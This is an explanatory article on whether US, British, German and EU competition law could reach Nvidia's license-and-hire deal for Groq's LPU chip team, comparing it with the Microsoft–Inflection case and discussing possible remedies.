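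Nvidia has planned at least two more generations of the LPU, according to Tom's Hardware. That is strong evidence against calling the deal a "killer acquisition", in which a company buys a rival to shut down its product. Haekens cites a study of the drug industry that found 5% to 7% of acquisitions fit that description.

It is less clear that customers got the chip sooner. If the current LPU is the one Groq announced in 2023, it might have reached the market without Nvidia. But Groq had been working on it for more than two years, and Nvidia could offer it to far more customers and connect it to systems they already used.

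Faster release also doesn't answer the concern about prices. Customers who wanted to avoid Nvidia could once buy from Groq, but Nvidia sells LPX as an addition to racks of its own GPUs. A better product may still cost more than it would have if another company had owned it. To show that, the government would need evidence, for example that customers had used Groq's offers to negotiate discounts from Nvidia.

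The fourfold lead in the benchmark shows a real benefit to customers who need speed, but it also suggests that they now have no close substitute. Buyers of inference chips in general, however, have several alternatives. Google makes its own AI chips, AMD sells GPUs, and when the Groq deal was announced, The American Bazaar named Cerebras among the startups competing with Nvidia in inference.

This evidence makes a Section 7 case possible but difficult. Groq was more clearly a rising competitor than most startups in these deals, and the government would not have to predict its exit from chip design because that has already happened. The government would still have to prove that Nvidia acquired assets and that losing Groq mattered to competition even though Cerebras and the large chipmakers remained. Judges could also consider a year or more of Nvidia's conduct after the deal, which so far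 includes developing a product many customers may want.

### The Sherman Act

Two older provisions don't require an acquisition of assets. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the license is an agreement. Quillian told the panel that the harm from these deals was too speculative for Section 1. That objection would no longer apply if Groq had promised Nvidia to stop designing chips. When competitors agree to stay out of each other's markets, courts usually condemn the agreement with little further analysis, unless it is a reasonable part of a larger legitimate deal. Nothing public suggests that Groq made such a promise.

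Section 2 applies to a company that has monopoly power and gained or kept it by improper means. Nvidia supplies about 90% of high-end data-center GPUs, which makes it a more natural target for such a case than most companies. The government wouldn't have to prove that Groq would have overtaken Nvidia. In the 2001 case against Microsoft, a federal appeals court said a monopolist could break the law by crushing "nascent, albeit unproven" competitors.

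But improper conduct would be hard to prove. In 1990 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, said that hiring a competitor's staff could be unlawful if the purpose was to keep them from the competitor rather than to use them. Nvidia has a good defense to that claim because it has put Groq's engineers to work on new chips. The government would have to focus on the whole arrangement with Groq, including the $17 billion Nvidia paid.

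The Meta case shows how waiting can weaken a Section 2 claim. The FTC sued in 2020 over purchases Meta had made in 2012 and 2014, and lost after a trial in 2025. The judge rejected the agency's definition of the market because Meta's services had come to resemble TikTok and YouTube. The attorneys general's article points out that this doesn't show what would have happened if Instagram had stayed independent, or what seemed likely in 2012. AI chips are changing at least as quickly as social media, so a case brought several years from now could face the same problem.

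The FTC can also sue over "unfair methods of competition" under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Quillian noted that courts doubt Section 5 reaches much further than the other antitrust laws.

### Why undoing the hiring is hard

When a completed merger breaks the law, the usual remedy is to make the buyer sell what it bought. Wright thinks that would be easier after a license-and-hire deal because the companies have no factories or other physical assets to separate. That may be true of the property, but an antitrust court, like the Delaware court, could not send the engineers back, and Groq no longer has a chip business for them to rejoin. Haekens asks how such an order could be compatible with employees' freedom to choose where they work.

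A judge could instead require Nvidia to license its improved LPU designs to another chipmaker on reasonable terms. To make the license useful, the order could let former Groq engineers move to that company without losing their unvested Nvidia stock. A more drastic order could require Nvidia to sell its whole LPU business and let the buyer recruit the staff. The panelists warned that there are few precedents for any of these orders.

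Separating the two businesses could also make the LPX rack worse for customers for some time, because Nvidia has designed the rack to share work with its GPUs. That gives a judge another reason to prefer a license or limits on future deals as a remedy.

### How Britain treated Microsoft and Inflection

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that brings two "enterprises" under common control, whether or not a company bought "assets". An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) explains why a team and its know-how could qualify.

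The CMA relied on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling about SeaFrance, a bankrupt ferry company. Eurotunnel, which operates the Channel Tunnel, had bought SeaFrance's ships while a workers' cooperative hired many of its former crew. The court distinguished "bare assets", which anyone could assemble by buying equipment and hiring people, from a combination that lets the buyer carry on an existing business. Such a combination must be worth more than the bare assets because its parts worked together before.

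Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. It said that Inflection's employees had each decided whether to accept a job, and that the deal didn't depend on how many did. It also said that the license was meant to protect them from lawsuits, and that Inflection still owned its products and could license its technology to anyone. Groq and Nvidia could make nearly all of these arguments.

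The CMA answered that Microsoft had gained a team with shared projects and ways of working, which it couldn't have recruited on the open market. The team continued at least its consumer AI work at Microsoft, while Inflection needed a temporary agreement for its former staff to help their replacements. The CMA therefore didn't need to rely on the license to reach its finding.

The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection wasn't much of a competitor. Its chatbot had few British users and wasn't gaining more, and rivals told the CMA they could easily copy its features. The Groq deal looks similar on whether it was a merger, but Groq looks like a stronger competitor than Inflection was.

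| What the CMA considered | Inflection | Groq |
|---|---|---|
| Who moved | Almost the whole team, including two founders | The founder, the president and, by the plaintiffs' account, nearly all the engineers |
| What the license covered | All the technology relevant to its models and chatbot | Its inference technology; detailed terms are not public |
| Whether the work continued at the buyer | Yes, on Microsoft's Copilot | Yes, on Nvidia's LPU |
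| Whether the target was growing | Little sign of it | Valuation up from $2.8 billion to $6.9 billion in about a year |

The CMA has probably run out of time to review the Groq deal. It has four months from when a merger is completed or the important facts become public, whichever is later. If that period began on December 24, 2025, it ended in late April 2026.

Britain has made its merger law easier to apply to large buyers. Since January 2025 the CMA has been able to review a merger if one company has at least a third of a British market and more than £350 million in British sales, as long as the other has some connection to the country. In such cases it no longer needs to show that the two companies' products overlap, as it had to with Microsoft's and Inflection's chatbots.

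### Germany and the European Union

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had earlier doubted that it could review the hiring of employees, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection*. It changed its position with its November 2024 finding on Inflection, which it announced in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024). Germany can review a deal worth more than €400 million even if the target has little revenue, but only if the target has substantial operations in the country, which Inflection did not. Nvidia's payment to Groq was far above €400 million, so German jurisdiction would depend on how much business Groq did there.

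The European Commission treated the Inflection deal as a merger because the deal moved Inflection's market position to Microsoft and the remaining company was changing its business, according to The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024). Groq's move from chips to cloud computing is a similar change.

But the Commission never decided whether the Inflection deal was harmful. Companies have to notify it of a deal only if their revenues exceed certain thresholds, which startups seldom reach. Seven member states had asked it to review the deal anyway. On September 3, 2024, in the Illumina-Grail case, the EU's highest court ruled that countries can't refer a deal they have no power to review themselves. All seven then withdrew their requests, according to a European Commission statement (2024).

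Some countries are filling the gap with "call-in" powers, which let an authority require a review of a deal below the usual thresholds. The Dutch regulator ACM asked for such a power when it withdrew its request. Italy already has one, and used it in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli software startup, to the Commission. The Commission approved the purchase that December, and Nvidia challenged the referral in court.

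Even a full EU review might not stop a deal like Groq's. Haekens finds that the Commission has tended to approve technology mergers that add less than five percentage points to the buyer's market share, and almost any startup would add less than that. National authorities can also challenge some completed deals by dominant companies under the 2023 *Towercast* ruling. But they have to show that the only remaining competitors depend on the dominant company's behavior, and Nvidia has a good argument that Google and AMD don't depend on its own.

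The EU's Digital Markets Act requires large platforms designated as "gatekeepers" to report their acquisitions, regardless of the target's revenue. Lucy Chambers, a lawyer at Weil, Gotshal & Manges, told the bar association panel that this requirement includes license-and-hire deals. The rule covers Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but not Nvidia, which the Commission has not designated as a gatekeeper.
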